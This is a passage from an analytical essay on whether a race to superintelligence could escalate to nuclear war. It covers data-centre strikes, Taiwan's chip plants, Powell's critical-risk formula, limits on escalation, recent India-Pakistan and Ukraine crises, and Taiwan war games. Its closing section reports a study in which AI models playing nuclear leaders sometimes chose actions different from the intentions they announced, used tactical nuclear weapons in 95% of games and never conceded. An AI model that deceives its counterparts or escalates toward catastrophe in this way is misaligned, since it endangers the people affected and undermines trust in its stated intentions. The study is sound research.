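The Iranian strikes are weak evidence about what would follow an attack on a nuclear power's own soil. The data centres Iran hit were in other countries, and The Conversation (2026) suggests Iran may have chosen them because they were easy to hit. Delaney expects China would fear fierce retaliation for strikes inside the United States, especially if Washington had publicly promised it. He adds that AI's importance to the economy and the military could make such strikes seem more aggressive than China intended.

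### Taiwan and the chip supply

Attacks on AI programmes are easier to imagine in a war that began over something else, most likely Taiwan. The model in *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* puts the number of leading chip-making and packaging plants at about ten or fewer worldwide, and destroying them would probably remove more than 90% of new AI computing power for years. China could also reach Taiwan's plants much more easily than data centres in the United States. Beijing might therefore see a blockade or attack as a way to slow American AI as well as take the island.

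An attack on the chip supply is most effective early, when there is little evidence that superintelligence is coming. By the time the danger is obvious, the leader may already have installed most of the chips it needs. An attack would also hurt China, which depends heavily on legal and smuggled imports of American-designed chips. A blockade could even help the leading American lab if it frightened the US government into taking over other companies' computers and giving them to that lab.

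Chips alone would be a poor reason for China to start a war, but they would raise the stakes of a crisis that had other causes. The United States would have more reason to defend Taiwan, and a Chinese government that expected to fall further behind in AI would have less reason to wait. In such a crisis, intrusions into AI labs that both sides had tolerated in peacetime might look like preparations for a wider attack, and automated military systems could leave leaders less time to check whether they were.

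Delaney notes that once fighting broke out over Taiwan, attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish. Such escalation is a more plausible route to nuclear war than a sudden missile strike on data centres.

### Shortening the uncertain period or preparing for it

In the Perry World House volume, Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the ambiguous period before AGI, when states are unsure what their rivals can do or intend. Governments that can't tell defensive measures from offensive ones tend to assume the worst. Her example is the early nuclear era, from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that a faster, more open race could be safer than a slow, secretive one. AGI might then help leaders avoid mistakes by simulating how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade.

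Miles Brundage argues in the same volume that speed is dangerous because competition pushes companies and countries to cut corners on safety. Kreps's case also depends on governments seeing a fair amount of one another's progress, which racing states have reason to hide. She estimates that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, while Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect it within a decade.

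Openness would mainly help prevent wars that start with a false alarm. When the cause is a commitment problem, better information can make war more likely, as Powell's example of Britain in 1939 shows. The clear moment Kreps hopes for may also never come. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, divides the race into phases, including one in which a single state is about to reach AGI, but warns that the phases might blur together if AGI doesn't arrive at a discrete, observable moment.

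Frelinger and Mueller, researchers at RAND, propose an "AGI Rideout" strategy that would prepare for either a fast or a slow transition rather than try to win the race or slow it down. The United States would make the AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's rapidly changing AI-enabled forces. The goal is to avoid disaster however AI develops and to keep as many options open as possible.

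Mazarr proposes a similar approach, in which the United States and China would also promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He wants the United States to disperse, conceal and harden its AI infrastructure, the opposite of what Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. He thinks the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could gain from striking first, while MAIM would keep both sides constantly ready to strike. He and two RAND colleagues have called the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

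The choice between these approaches depends largely on how fast AI advances. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no state gets a sudden chance to dominate. If he is right, sabotage would prevent little. But if the leader could gain a decisive advantage within months, hardened data centres would deprive a lagging state of its mildest way to stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

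Hardening data centres could also give the lagging state a deadline for attacking, because an underground data centre would take years to build and would be easiest to attack before it was finished. Spreading ordinary data centres over more sites would probably cause less alarm, but companies currently have strong practical reasons to concentrate their chips in a few enormous data centres.

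## What could stop a war between nuclear powers from growing

A war that began with an attack on an AI programme could stop well short of a full nuclear exchange, because both governments would still have cities to lose. They might be held back by fear of retaliation, limits that both sides recognise, the norm against nuclear use, hotlines and treaties, or a shared interest in ending the war. Premise 3 is that nothing would reliably make them stop. These restraints worked, or at least did not fail, between states that could accept losing the dispute, but they would have more difficulty restraining a state that expects to be subjugated.

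### Threats that leave something to chance

A state once had to defeat its enemy's army before it could destroy its enemy's cities. Nuclear missiles removed that requirement, so even a country that is losing on the battlefield can devastate the winner. Fearon, in the Perry World House volume, takes this point from the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling. This ability gives both sides a strong reason to avoid a full nuclear war. It also makes the threat of one hard to believe, because a government that launched its whole arsenal over a bombed data centre would be inviting its own destruction.

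Schelling argued that a state can get around this problem by threatening to do something that might lead to nuclear war without anyone choosing war. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance", the title of a chapter in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960). If a state puts its missiles on alert or sends troops into a disputed area, nobody fully controls what happens next, and an accident or a misread radar screen could start a nuclear exchange. The rival can believe such a threat because the state only has to be willing to run some risk to carry it out.

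Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction. The states bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, or by using a few nuclear weapons, and the side willing to bid more tends to get its way. A state that has lost every conventional battle can still raise its bid, so how much each side cares about the result matters at least as much as the size of its forces.

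Powell (2003) showed in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* that the comparison between a nuclear crisis and an auction can be made exact. In an ordinary auction only the winner pays, but in a nuclear crisis both sides bear the risk, and its size depends on when the loser gives up. If one state would accept a 10% chance of catastrophe and the other gives way at 3%, both will have run a 3% risk. Powell adds that neither state needs to be reckless for this to happen, since each may hate raising the risk but hate backing down more.

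### How much risk a desperate state would accept

A state's critical risk is the highest chance of disaster it will run before it prefers to give way. Let F be the value of standing firm if the rival then backs down, Y the value of yielding, and D the value of disaster. If the chance of disaster is r, standing firm is worth (1 − r)F + rD. That is better than yielding as long as

r < (F − Y)/(F − D)

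In an ordinary dispute, a state might value standing firm successfully at 0, yielding at −5 and nuclear war at −100. The highest risk of nuclear war it will accept to avoid yielding is then 5/100, or 5%. If yielding means subjugation, valued at −80, the limit rises to 80/100, or 80%. The state will accept 16 times the risk, even though nuclear war is just as bad in both cases.

Fear of retaliation still restrains that state a little, since it would give way if disaster were certain. The restraint disappears only if its leaders think subjugation is worse than nuclear war. They could then threaten a deliberate nuclear attack and mean it, and would not need to leave anything to chance. Powell's model does not cover this case because it assumes that each side would rather give in than suffer a nuclear strike.

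The formula also assumes that standing firm always works unless disaster comes first. A laggard might hold out, survive, and find that the leader has finished its superintelligence anyway. If q is the chance that the leader backs down, y is the cost of yielding, and the laggard yields when the leader doesn't back down, the limit in this example becomes qy/(100 − (1 − q)y).

| Chance that the rival backs down | Limit if yielding costs 5 | Limit if yielding costs 80 |
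|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 80% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 67% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 29% |

A laggard that thinks the leader will never stop has much less reason to hold out, however much it fears the result. Doubt about whether yielding would lead to subjugation also lowers the limit. If the laggard thinks yielding is equally likely to bring a loss of 80 or a loss of 5, the average loss is 42.5 and the original limit falls from 80% to 42.5%.

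Even these lower figures are maximums, and a state would usually stop well before reaching its limit. In one of Powell's examples, a state would accept a risk of up to 10% if that were sure to bring victory, and it thinks there is an even chance that its rival's limit is 10% or less. It runs a risk of only about 1.5%, because holding out a little longer would make victory only somewhat more likely, which isn't worth the extra danger.

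Repeated decisions make disaster more likely. A government that runs a 5% risk of disaster and survives may face the same choice the next day, with the same reasons to continue. Over ten such decisions, the total risk is about 40%, which the government might never have accepted at the start.

The formula also treats disaster as a single event, although one nuclear explosion over the ocean is very different from the loss of every large city. The numbers that go into it must also be estimated, and Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, stressed that estimates of the payoffs and risks are subjective. He concluded that successful blackmail is an art rather than a matter of logic.

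### Why desperation alone doesn't cause a war

In Powell's model, a laggard with a limit of 80% can make war less likely. Suppose that the leader would lose only 10 by pausing its AI programme, which gives it a limit of 10%, and that both governments know both figures. The leader can see that the laggard will accept more risk, so it pauses at once and there is no crisis. Crises happen when each side thinks it may be the more determined one.

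The leader in an AI race could easily misjudge this. If it had no plans to dominate anyone, it might doubt that the laggard feared subjugation and treat the laggard's threats as a bluff. The leader might also be desperate itself if it expected the laggard to use any pause to overtake it. It could then put the harm of yielding at 80 too, and both states would accept enormous risks.

Theorists of nuclear deterrence usually expect the side defending the status quo to be more determined. *Just Like Yesterday?* (Avey, 2023) cites Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann's finding that nuclear weapons help states deter attacks but not force changes on others. In a conflict over superintelligence, however, both sides could see themselves as the defender, because the laggard would be protecting its independence and the leader would be protecting research on its own soil.

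### Limits that both sides can recognise

Enemies can limit a war without signing anything. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described tacit bargaining, in which adversaries watch and interpret each other's behaviour, each knowing that the other does the same. In the Korean War, the United States generally did not bomb bases inside China, and the communist side left American bases in Japan alone. Such limits work best when they follow a conspicuous line, such as a border or the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. A limit of five nuclear weapons would be a poor one because five is no more natural a stopping point than six.

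Herman Kahn, another strategist of the period, thought escalation could stop at many points. His 1965 book *On Escalation* describes a ladder of 44 rungs, from a crisis that is mostly for show to a "spasm" war in which both sides fire everything they have. Nuclear weapons are first used on rung 15, so about two-thirds of the ladder lies beyond that point. Kahn wanted to show that leaders would still have choices after the first nuclear explosion. But a war can pause on a rung only if both sides recognize it as a stopping point, and the United States' adversaries had not agreed to Kahn's list.

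In most imagined wars between great powers, the fighting begins in a third country and each side hopes to keep its homeland out of it. A war over AI would probably break that limit, one of the clearest, at the start, because the laggard would be bombing data centres that are mostly in the leader's homeland. The most obvious remaining limit would then be the one against using nuclear weapons, and a laggard with few long-range conventional weapons might break that too.

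Limited wars also give both sides time to think, but the side that is behind in AI may not want that time. If the leader's AI kept improving during a ceasefire, the laggard would fall further behind. So a lasting pause would probably have to cover AI research as well as the fighting, and both governments would have to work out how to verify the research pause in the middle of a war.

Schelling thought that even nuclear explosions could be a form of bargaining. In July 1961, when the Soviet Union was threatening West Berlin, President Kennedy read a memo in which Schelling advised that any nuclear weapons used there should serve to frighten Soviet leaders rather than to win the battle. Gavin writes in *Book Review Roundtable* that the plan was weak because Soviet leaders might have mistaken the signal for the start of a general attack and launched their own weapons before they could be destroyed.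 An American president who foresaw this would have had a reason to start with a massive strike or never to fire at all.

A limited nuclear strike by a country that is behind in AI could also be mistaken for the start of a larger attack, because the target would have only minutes to judge whether more weapons were coming. *Entanglement* describes Russian strategists who think Russia might have to use a few nuclear weapons to stop a long conventional air campaign by NATO.

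### The norm against nuclear use

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Nina Tannenwald, writing in Gavin's roundtable, calls this the most important fact of the nuclear age and thinks a norm, or even a taboo, may help to preserve it. A norm is a shared expectation about proper behaviour. A taboo is stronger, because people who hold one hardly consider breaking it. The theory can explain, better than fear of retaliation can, why nuclear powers have accepted stalemate or defeat against countries without nuclear weapons, as the United States did in Vietnam and the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan.

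It is hard to tell how much of the restraint comes from the norm. Leaders may also have held back because nuclear weapons had little military use in those wars, or because they feared others would copy them. None of those governments expected defeat to end its country's independence. A norm works partly through shame and lost reputation, which would matter less to rulers who thought their state was about to disappear.

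The norm would also be easiest to break with the kind of attack that a laggard might find most useful, a high-altitude explosion aimed at electronics. Such an explosion would kill few people directly, so a government might persuade itself that the norm doesn't really forbid it. After such an attack, the norm would offer little protection. Cimbala (2012), in *On Nuclear War*, expects any first use to destroy the norm and leave both sides anticipating retaliation and further escalation.

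### Hotlines and treaties in December 2026

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after slow communication had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. Later agreements set rules for warships that met at sea and required each side to give notice of missile launches. Arms-control treaties also created a habit of contact through inspections and exchanges of data, which gave each side a regular view of the other's forces.

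Much of that system is gone. Inspections under New START stopped in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, three years before the treaty expired. The United States and China never had a comparable treaty. They have had a military telephone link since 2008, but China's defence minister refused a call in February 2023, after an American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon. In 2024 China suspended arms-control talks to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. The new "joint guardrails" on AI might eventually provide another channel.

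Washington's channel to Moscow has lost the treaty that gave it routine work, and its channel to Beijing has been unreliable in disputes much milder than a war. Working channels would be most useful for correcting mistakes, such as Washington blaming Beijing for Russian sabotage. A leader who wanted to offer terms would also need a quick way to do so, though good communication can't make subjugation acceptable.

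### Why control might break down

The best-known case that leaders could not control a nuclear war comes from the Australian strategist Desmond Ball. Lin (1983) condensed his argument in *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?* Massive retaliation needs only some surviving weapons and one order to fire. A controlled war is much more demanding, because leaders must find out what the enemy has hit, choose a suitable reply, reach the right units and keep talking to the enemy, perhaps for weeks.

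Ball thought the American command system could not do all this under attack. Airborne command posts eventually have to land. The stations that control satellites were few and unprotected, and an electromagnetic pulse could disable much of the equipment. The American hotline terminals were only in the national command centres, so an attack on Washington would have cut the line. Ball estimated that 2% of Soviet warheads could leave the system unable to support a measured response. Leaders who knew this would also feel pressure to use their weapons before they lost the ability to give orders.

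*Doubts about nuclear war abilities*, a newspaper report from the same period, cites another institute's estimate that leaders would probably lack the information for full control after 50 to 100 nuclear detonations. That is a small part of a large arsenal but far more than limited use. Ball did not think one or a few explosions would bring down the whole system. He thought anything beyond that would leave leaders to choose between large-scale retaliation and no response, and a government in that position could still choose not to respond.

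These estimates describe the technology of about 1980, and today's American system may be tougher. Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* regards the growing vulnerability of other countries' command systems as a greater danger than the ageing parts of the American one, partly because those countries might take risky steps to protect themselves. If the country ahead in AI hacked its rival's command network to prevent retaliation, it would increase this danger. The attack might stop some launches, but it would also stop the rival's government from ordering a ceasefire. Bracken (2020), in *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3*, warns that attacks on enemy communications make uncontrolled escalation more likely, and thinks the United States has not been clear with itself about what it is doing.

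A war could also endanger nuclear forces before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. In *Inadvertent Nuclear War?*, Posen (1982) studied a possible war on NATO's northern flank, where Western navies hunting Soviet submarines might have sunk some that carried nuclear missiles. Posen (1992) developed the argument in *Inadvertent Escalation*, which describes how ordinary air, land and naval operations can wear down the enemy's nuclear forces and lead its leaders to wonder whether they should fire while they can. This can happen without an accident and without any leader wanting nuclear war.

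Inadvertent escalation is more likely because modern states use the same bases, satellites and command posts for nuclear and conventional weapons. Acton (2018) reports that some Chinese missile bases are responsible for both nuclear and conventional missiles, and that China, Russia and the United States all appear to plan conventional attacks on such shared targets. The Pentagon acknowledged in 2019 that attacks on the command centres of China's conventional missiles could weaken China's control of its nuclear ones and create pressure to "use or lose" them, according to Defense News' *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation*. A state that was behind in AI and already suspected the leader of planning to disarm it would be especially likely to see such an attack as the start of that attempt.

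Kroenig and Massa, of the Atlantic Council, argue that "use it or lose it" is a false dilemma. A state that is losing some of its nuclear weapons has better choices than starting a nuclear war, such as hiding the rest or warning the attacker to stop. This is a good argument, because firing early brings on the retaliation the state hopes to avoid, but it is less convincing for a laggard that expects its remaining weapons to be useless within months. Kroenig and Massa add that states have often used weapons that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads without causing a nuclear war. That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of those attacks hit countries that had no nuclear weapons.

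### How a nuclear war could stop early

Nuclear war is so destructive that both sides have a reason to end it. Charles Glaser, another contributor to Gavin's roundtable, estimates that losing somewhere between tens and a few hundred targets would ruin a superpower's society. Even a force damaged in a limited exchange could probably still destroy many of them. Cimbala therefore argues that deterrence can work during a war as well as before it. Each side can bargain with the weapons it has left, but it loses that leverage once it fires them.

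Cimbala bases his case on the assumptions that even a nuclear war would begin with political aims, that leaders from different cultures could recognise some common rules about fighting and stopping, and that time pressure would not always overwhelm them. He calls these assumptions controversial but not impossible. He also warns that survivors might demand revenge, governments might not know what forces the enemy had left, and attacks on command systems might leave nobody able to negotiate or enforce a ceasefire.

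The war could be easier to end early if the laggard had attacked to stop the leader's AI programme and succeeded, because it would then have little reason to go further. The leader would still have to decide whether to retaliate against a state that was ready to stop. If the attack failed, the laggard would fear subjugation as much as before and have fewer options.

In that situation the leader's terms would matter more than its weapons. Suppose it offered to halt its programme under inspection and leave the laggard's government in place, and the laggard believed enough of this to rate the harm from yielding at 30 rather than 80. The laggard's critical risk would fall from 80% to 30%. A demand for unconditional surrender would raise it again. The leader's promises would be weak for the same reason as peacetime ones, but it would now have fresh proof of how much it could lose by breaking them.

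Robert Jervis, whose 1989 book *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* is the subject of the roundtable, would not have trusted any plan to fight a controlled nuclear war. He started from the premise that nobody can win an all-out nuclear war. A state with superior forces at one level of violence still can't dictate where the fighting stops, because its enemy can always raise the risk again. Tannenwald reports that some of the people who drafted the 2018 American nuclear strategy, which included options for limited use, privately doubted that a limited nuclear war was possible.

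Jervis described escalation as "neither impossible nor certain" and thought that the fear of it made leaders careful. Avey finds that even Jervis's recent critics, who expect nuclear powers to compete fiercely, argue in their books that a major war between those powers is unlikely.

### Having no guarantee and expecting the worst

People who argue for premise 3 often start from the claim that no restraint is guaranteed to work and conclude that escalation is likely. Ball, Jervis and Posen support the initial claim well, but none of them estimates the probability of escalation, which the conclusion requires.

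Suppose there are five restraints and each fails half the time. If they fail independently, all five fail together in only about 3% of wars. But assuming independence is too optimistic, because one event could defeat several restraints. An attack on command systems could remove the hotline, the means of recognising limits and the ability to arrange a ceasefire, and a government's despair could weaken both the norm against nuclear use and the fear of retaliation. The dispute is about how likely it is that some common cause would defeat all five. If that chance is 20%, the overall chance that they all fail is about 22%, and if it is 60%, the overall chance is about 61%.

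Theory gives some reason to think the chance of escalation would be higher in a war over AI than in the Cold War crises that shaped the theory, because the side that is behind has more to lose by yielding and the first targets may be in the leading side's homeland. But it gives no reason to choose 60% over 20%. History also gives reason not to assume that leaders simply lose control. RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II-5* quotes Trachtenberg's objection that the theory of inadvertent war depends to an extraordinary degree on one interpretation of July 1914, and German leaders in that crisis knew they were risking a continental war.

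Decisions that governments make in peacetime might also affect how far a war escalates. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Emerging Risks and Declining Norms in the Age of Technological Innovation* argues that politics would almost certainly be the main cause of a war between nuclear powers, but that doctrine and technology could be pivotal in escalating it. Governments can change both beforehand, for example by moving nuclear command posts away from conventional ones or by keeping AI projects off the networks that carry military orders. Each step would remove one way for a limited attack to look like the start of an attempt to destroy a country's nuclear forces, though neither would make the side that is behind in AI less afraid of losing.

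## What nuclear crises and war games show about escalation

Nuclear-armed states have fought each other several times, and all of those fights stayed conventional. But in some war games, one side used nuclear weapons and the other side's reply led to the destruction of cities in both countries. Premise 3, that nothing reliable stops escalation, needs both kinds of evidence. Real crises help show whether a war between nuclear powers goes nuclear at all. Only theory and games can suggest what would happen after the first nuclear strike, because nobody has ever used a nuclear weapon against another nuclear power.

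### India and Pakistan in 1999 and 2025

In the spring of 1999, a year after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers posing as Kashmiri militants seized mountain positions near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India took about two months to drive them out and lost more than 500 soldiers. Its government let the air force bomb the positions but forbade pilots to cross the dividing line, a restriction that protected the Pakistani supply routes on the other side. Pakistan kept its air force almost entirely out of the battle.

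Bruce Riedel, who worked for President Clinton at the time, later wrote that American intelligence had seen signs of Pakistan preparing nuclear missiles. Pakistani officials deny this. On 4 July Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, met Clinton in Washington and agreed to withdraw. In October the army overthrew him after months of quarrels that the war had made worse. Sharif had accepted a defeat that was dangerous for him personally, a situation in which Goemans would expect some leaders to fight on.

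The fighting in May 2025 moved much faster. Gunmen had killed 26 civilians in Indian-run Kashmir in April. On 7 May India struck nine sites it linked to militants and said it had not targeted Pakistan's armed forces. Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft, and both sides sent drones. By 10 May each was attacking the other's air bases, and they agreed to a ceasefire that day. Neither had sent ground troops across the border, and their fighter pilots had mostly fired from inside their own airspace. Pakistan signalled that the body controlling its nuclear weapons would meet, but its defence minister then said no meeting was planned.

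These wars are good evidence against the strongest form of premise 3. India's 2025 strikes on bases with probable nuclear roles did not set off the inadvertent escalation that Posen feared. But the limits on Indian air strikes have been loosening. In 1999 Indian pilots stayed on their side of the Line of Control, in 2019 they bombed a site in Pakistan proper, and in 2025 India struck air bases deep inside the country.

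India and Pakistan could also stop fighting without losing anything vital, and the United States pressed them to stop, though India says the two sides settled the 2025 ceasefire directly. In a war between the United States and China, no outside power would have that much influence over the two sides.

### Ukraine in the autumn of 2022

In early September 2022 the Ukrainian army broke through Russian lines in the Kharkiv region and retook thousands of square kilometres within days. Further south, about 30,000 Russian troops held the city of Kherson with a wide river and damaged bridges behind them. On 21 September President Putin called up 300,000 reservists and said that he would defend Russia by all available means and that this was not a bluff. Nine days later he declared Kherson and three other Ukrainian regions part of Russia. By Moscow's definition, any further Ukrainian advance would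 then be an attack on Russian soil.

*Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025) cites the journalist Bob Woodward's report that American intelligence saw a 50% chance that Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled the Russians in Kherson. Woodward also writes that the White House estimate had risen from 5% to 10% before it reached 50%. David Sanger of the *New York Times* gives a similar figure, but for a Ukrainian breakthrough that threatened Crimea. On 6 October 2022, President Biden said the world had not faced the prospect of "Armageddon" since the Cuban missile crisis.

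The United States had already begun to warn Russia. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in late September that nuclear use would have "catastrophic consequences" for Russia, and that he had spelled them out in private. On 21 October the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, called his Russian counterpart, Sergei Shoigu. By Woodward's account, Austin said that if Russia used nuclear weapons, the United States would reconsider every limit it had put on its actions in Ukraine. Two days later Shoigu called several Western ministers and alleged that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. They rejected the claim and feared it was a pretext for escalation. In early November Xi Jinping publicly opposed the use or threat of nuclear weapons.

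Russia announced on 9 November that it would leave Kherson, and it withdrew its troops across the river within days. The 50% estimate depended on those troops being encircled, which never happened, so the outcome can't show whether the estimate was too high. Perhaps the warnings worked, or Putin retreated early to avoid having to choose, or he had never seriously considered using nuclear weapons and wanted the West to think he had. American officials said throughout that they saw no sign of Russia moving nuclear warheads.

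Even if Ukraine had trapped the Russian troops and Putin had not used nuclear weapons, that would have been weak evidence about how likely he had been to use them. Someone who had thought the chance of nuclear use in an encirclement was equally likely to be 50% or 5% would then have favoured 5% by only about two to one.

The retreat shows that a nuclear power can suffer a humiliating defeat and withdraw from land it has just claimed as its own. But Putin kept his office, his army and most of the territory he had taken. A laggard that expected to lose its independence would have no such position to fall back on.

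### How much a record of survival proves

Nuclear-armed states have fought each other directly about five times, on a generous count. The Soviet Union and China fought in 1969, India and Pakistan in 1999, 2019 and 2025, and India and China in 2020, when soldiers killed one another with clubs and stones. If each clash had carried a 20% chance of nuclear use, the chance of all five staying conventional would still have been 33%. The record therefore makes a very high risk unlikely, but five clashes are too few to show whether the risk is closer to 1% or 20%.

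Adding near misses makes the sample larger but less reliable. Governments hide some of them for decades, and retired officials have reasons to make others sound closer than they were. Most people would count the autumn of 2022 as a near miss whether Putin was a day from ordering a nuclear strike or never came close. Lists of near misses also leave out the many tense weeks when nothing went wrong, so nobody can use them to work out how often tense periods go wrong.

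Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, adds that the norm against nuclear use may look strong only because of survivorship bias, since every great-power crisis available for study ended without nuclear use. This concern is serious for full nuclear war, which might leave few people to study it, but less so for limited use. Historians would have survived a single nuclear explosion over Kashmir or Ukraine and recorded it, so the absence of any nuclear attack since 1945 is evidence of restraint.

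### What players did in Cold War games

War games let researchers watch what players do after a simulated nuclear strike, but the players know that nobody will die. They may take risks that a real leader would refuse, or fire just to find out what the other team will do. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes how much this mattered in the early 1950s, when two groups at RAND built games about nuclear war. The mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists held back. The main difference between the games was that the social scientists' version was realistic enough to engage the players' emotions.

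In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), the political scientist Reid Pauly studied the records of 26 war games that American officials and officers played between 1958 and 1972. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even when the enemy had none. This is some of the best evidence on how leaders' advisers would behave, because many of the players held jobs in which they might have advised a president in a real crisis. But they were Americans playing the strongest country in the world, so the games are weaker evidence of how a state facing ruin would act.

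Proud Prophet, played in Washington in June 1983, is the war game most often cited as proof that a limited nuclear war can't stay limited. Several hundred officers and officials spent about two weeks simulating a war with the Soviet Union. According to Paul Bracken, who took part and described the game in *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012), the actual defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff secretly made decisions through stand-ins. The American side tried limited nuclear strikes, which the Soviet side took for an assault on its homeland. The Soviet side answered with an enormous salvo, and half a billion people died in the game's first exchanges.

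Bracken published this account almost thirty years after the game, and the Pentagon has released only a heavily redacted version of the official report. Outsiders therefore can't fully check how the war grew or how the organisers calculated the deaths. Proud Prophet also ran only once, so even if Bracken remembers it perfectly, it shows that limited strikes can lead to full nuclear war, not that they usually do.

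### Facing defeat on Taiwan

The most useful games for premise 3 are a series that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Confronting Armageddon* (Mark Cancian, 2024) describes 15 runs of a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2028, with 85 participants in all. Members of the American intelligence community played China. Players could use nuclear weapons whenever they chose and then had to deal with the consequences. Most earlier games had either scripted the first nuclear explosion or ended with it.

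The invasion usually began well. Then China's landing fleet took heavy losses, and by the third to fifth week its troops on the island were running out of supplies. Twelve China teams reached this point. Many thought a clear defeat might bring down the Communist Party, and seven chose to "gamble for resurrection", taking a desperate risk to rescue a failing campaign. They typically used 12 to 30 nuclear weapons. The outcome then depended on how the United States responded.

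| American reply to Chinese nuclear use | Games | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrew from the war | 2 | China kept part of Taiwan |
| All-out attack on China's nuclear forces | 1 | China kept part of Taiwan |
| Attack on cities, or on targets inside them | 3 | Full strategic exchange |
| Attack on Chinese invasion forces | 1 | China lost its forces on Taiwan, and the island's status did not change |

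Three of the seven games in which China used nuclear weapons to avoid defeat became full nuclear wars. The third row includes games in which American teams aimed at military or economic sites but killed huge numbers of civilians because the sites were in cities. *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* (Cancian 2025) explains that China survived the kind of attack in the second row with enough mobile missiles to destroy several American cities and force a settlement. Many people would call that a full nuclear war too, which would raise the count to four.

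Mark Cancian and his colleagues warn against reading those proportions as probabilities. Even if the seven games were a random sample, three out of seven would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 80%. The designers also cast the players as military commanders and minimized political factors. A real president or party leader might have rejected the commanders' recommendations. The China teams acted on American beliefs about Beijing, which may be wrong.

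The players' reasons are probably more informative than the counts. The China teams based their decisions on how bad defeat would be and whether they had a tolerable way out. They knew the United States had far more nuclear weapons, but whether it might hit them with 300 warheads or 1,000 made no difference to them. The other five teams that faced defeat did not use nuclear weapons. Cancian and Heginbotham conclude that American diplomacy did much more than nuclear threats to dissuade China from gambling. This fits the idea of critical risk, since milder terms make a state less willing to risk disaster. A state that was behind in an AI race would be in much the same position as those China teams if it thought its regime was finished.

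The games gave less support to theories of accidental escalation. Neither American strikes on the Chinese mainland nor conventional attacks on Chinese nuclear forces provoked a nuclear reply. But in one of two separate Taiwan exercises described by CNAS (2023), the China team fired a low-yield nuclear weapon at Guam in response to attacks on its mainland. Games are also a poor test of confusion in war, because the players sit in a quiet room with working communications.

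The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, drew a more hopeful conclusion from its own Taiwan exercise (2026). It expected strong pressure to use nuclear weapons in the region, particularly on the American-led side, but thought both sides could avoid a large-scale nuclear exchange. It also found that the United States would run short of smaller nuclear weapons. Heritage had already been campaigning for a bigger arsenal, a case that depends on being able to control a limited nuclear war. The CSIS research was not independent either, since the Defense Department paid for it.

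The Taiwan games make it plausible that a cornered government would use nuclear weapons, and they show several ways the war could then end. In the CSIS games, the one limited American strike used eight warheads against troops on Taiwan, and the fighting stopped. A war over AI might involve no invasion force to hit. In that case, if the laggard set off a nuclear weapon high above the leader's territory to wreck its data centres, the leader would have to choose between nuclear strikes on the laggard's homeland and no nuclear reply.

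### Whether the public would object

Voters might restrain a democratic leader less than the norm against nuclear use suggests. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on an al-Qaeda laboratory. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when the two were equally likely to succeed, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed.

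In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino presented survey respondents with a war in which the United States could either lose 20,000 more soldiers in an invasion or force Iran to surrender by dropping a nuclear weapon on a city. Nearly 60% approved of the nuclear attack if it killed 100,000 civilians, and approval was about the same if it killed two million.

Neither al-Qaeda nor Iran could have answered with nuclear weapons, so these surveys measure the norm without the fear of nuclear retaliation. They suggest that the norm is fairly weak among the American public when nuclear use seems to save American lives. People might answer very differently if the enemy could destroy their own city, or if they had to give the order themselves.

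### Nuclear crises played by AI models

Payne, of King's College London, had AI models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers. He used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Now and then the program simulated an accident by replacing a player's choice with a more violent one, and the opponent could not tell that the player hadn't chosen it.

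At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. Full strategic war was rare, occurring only three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action that the accident rule raised to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

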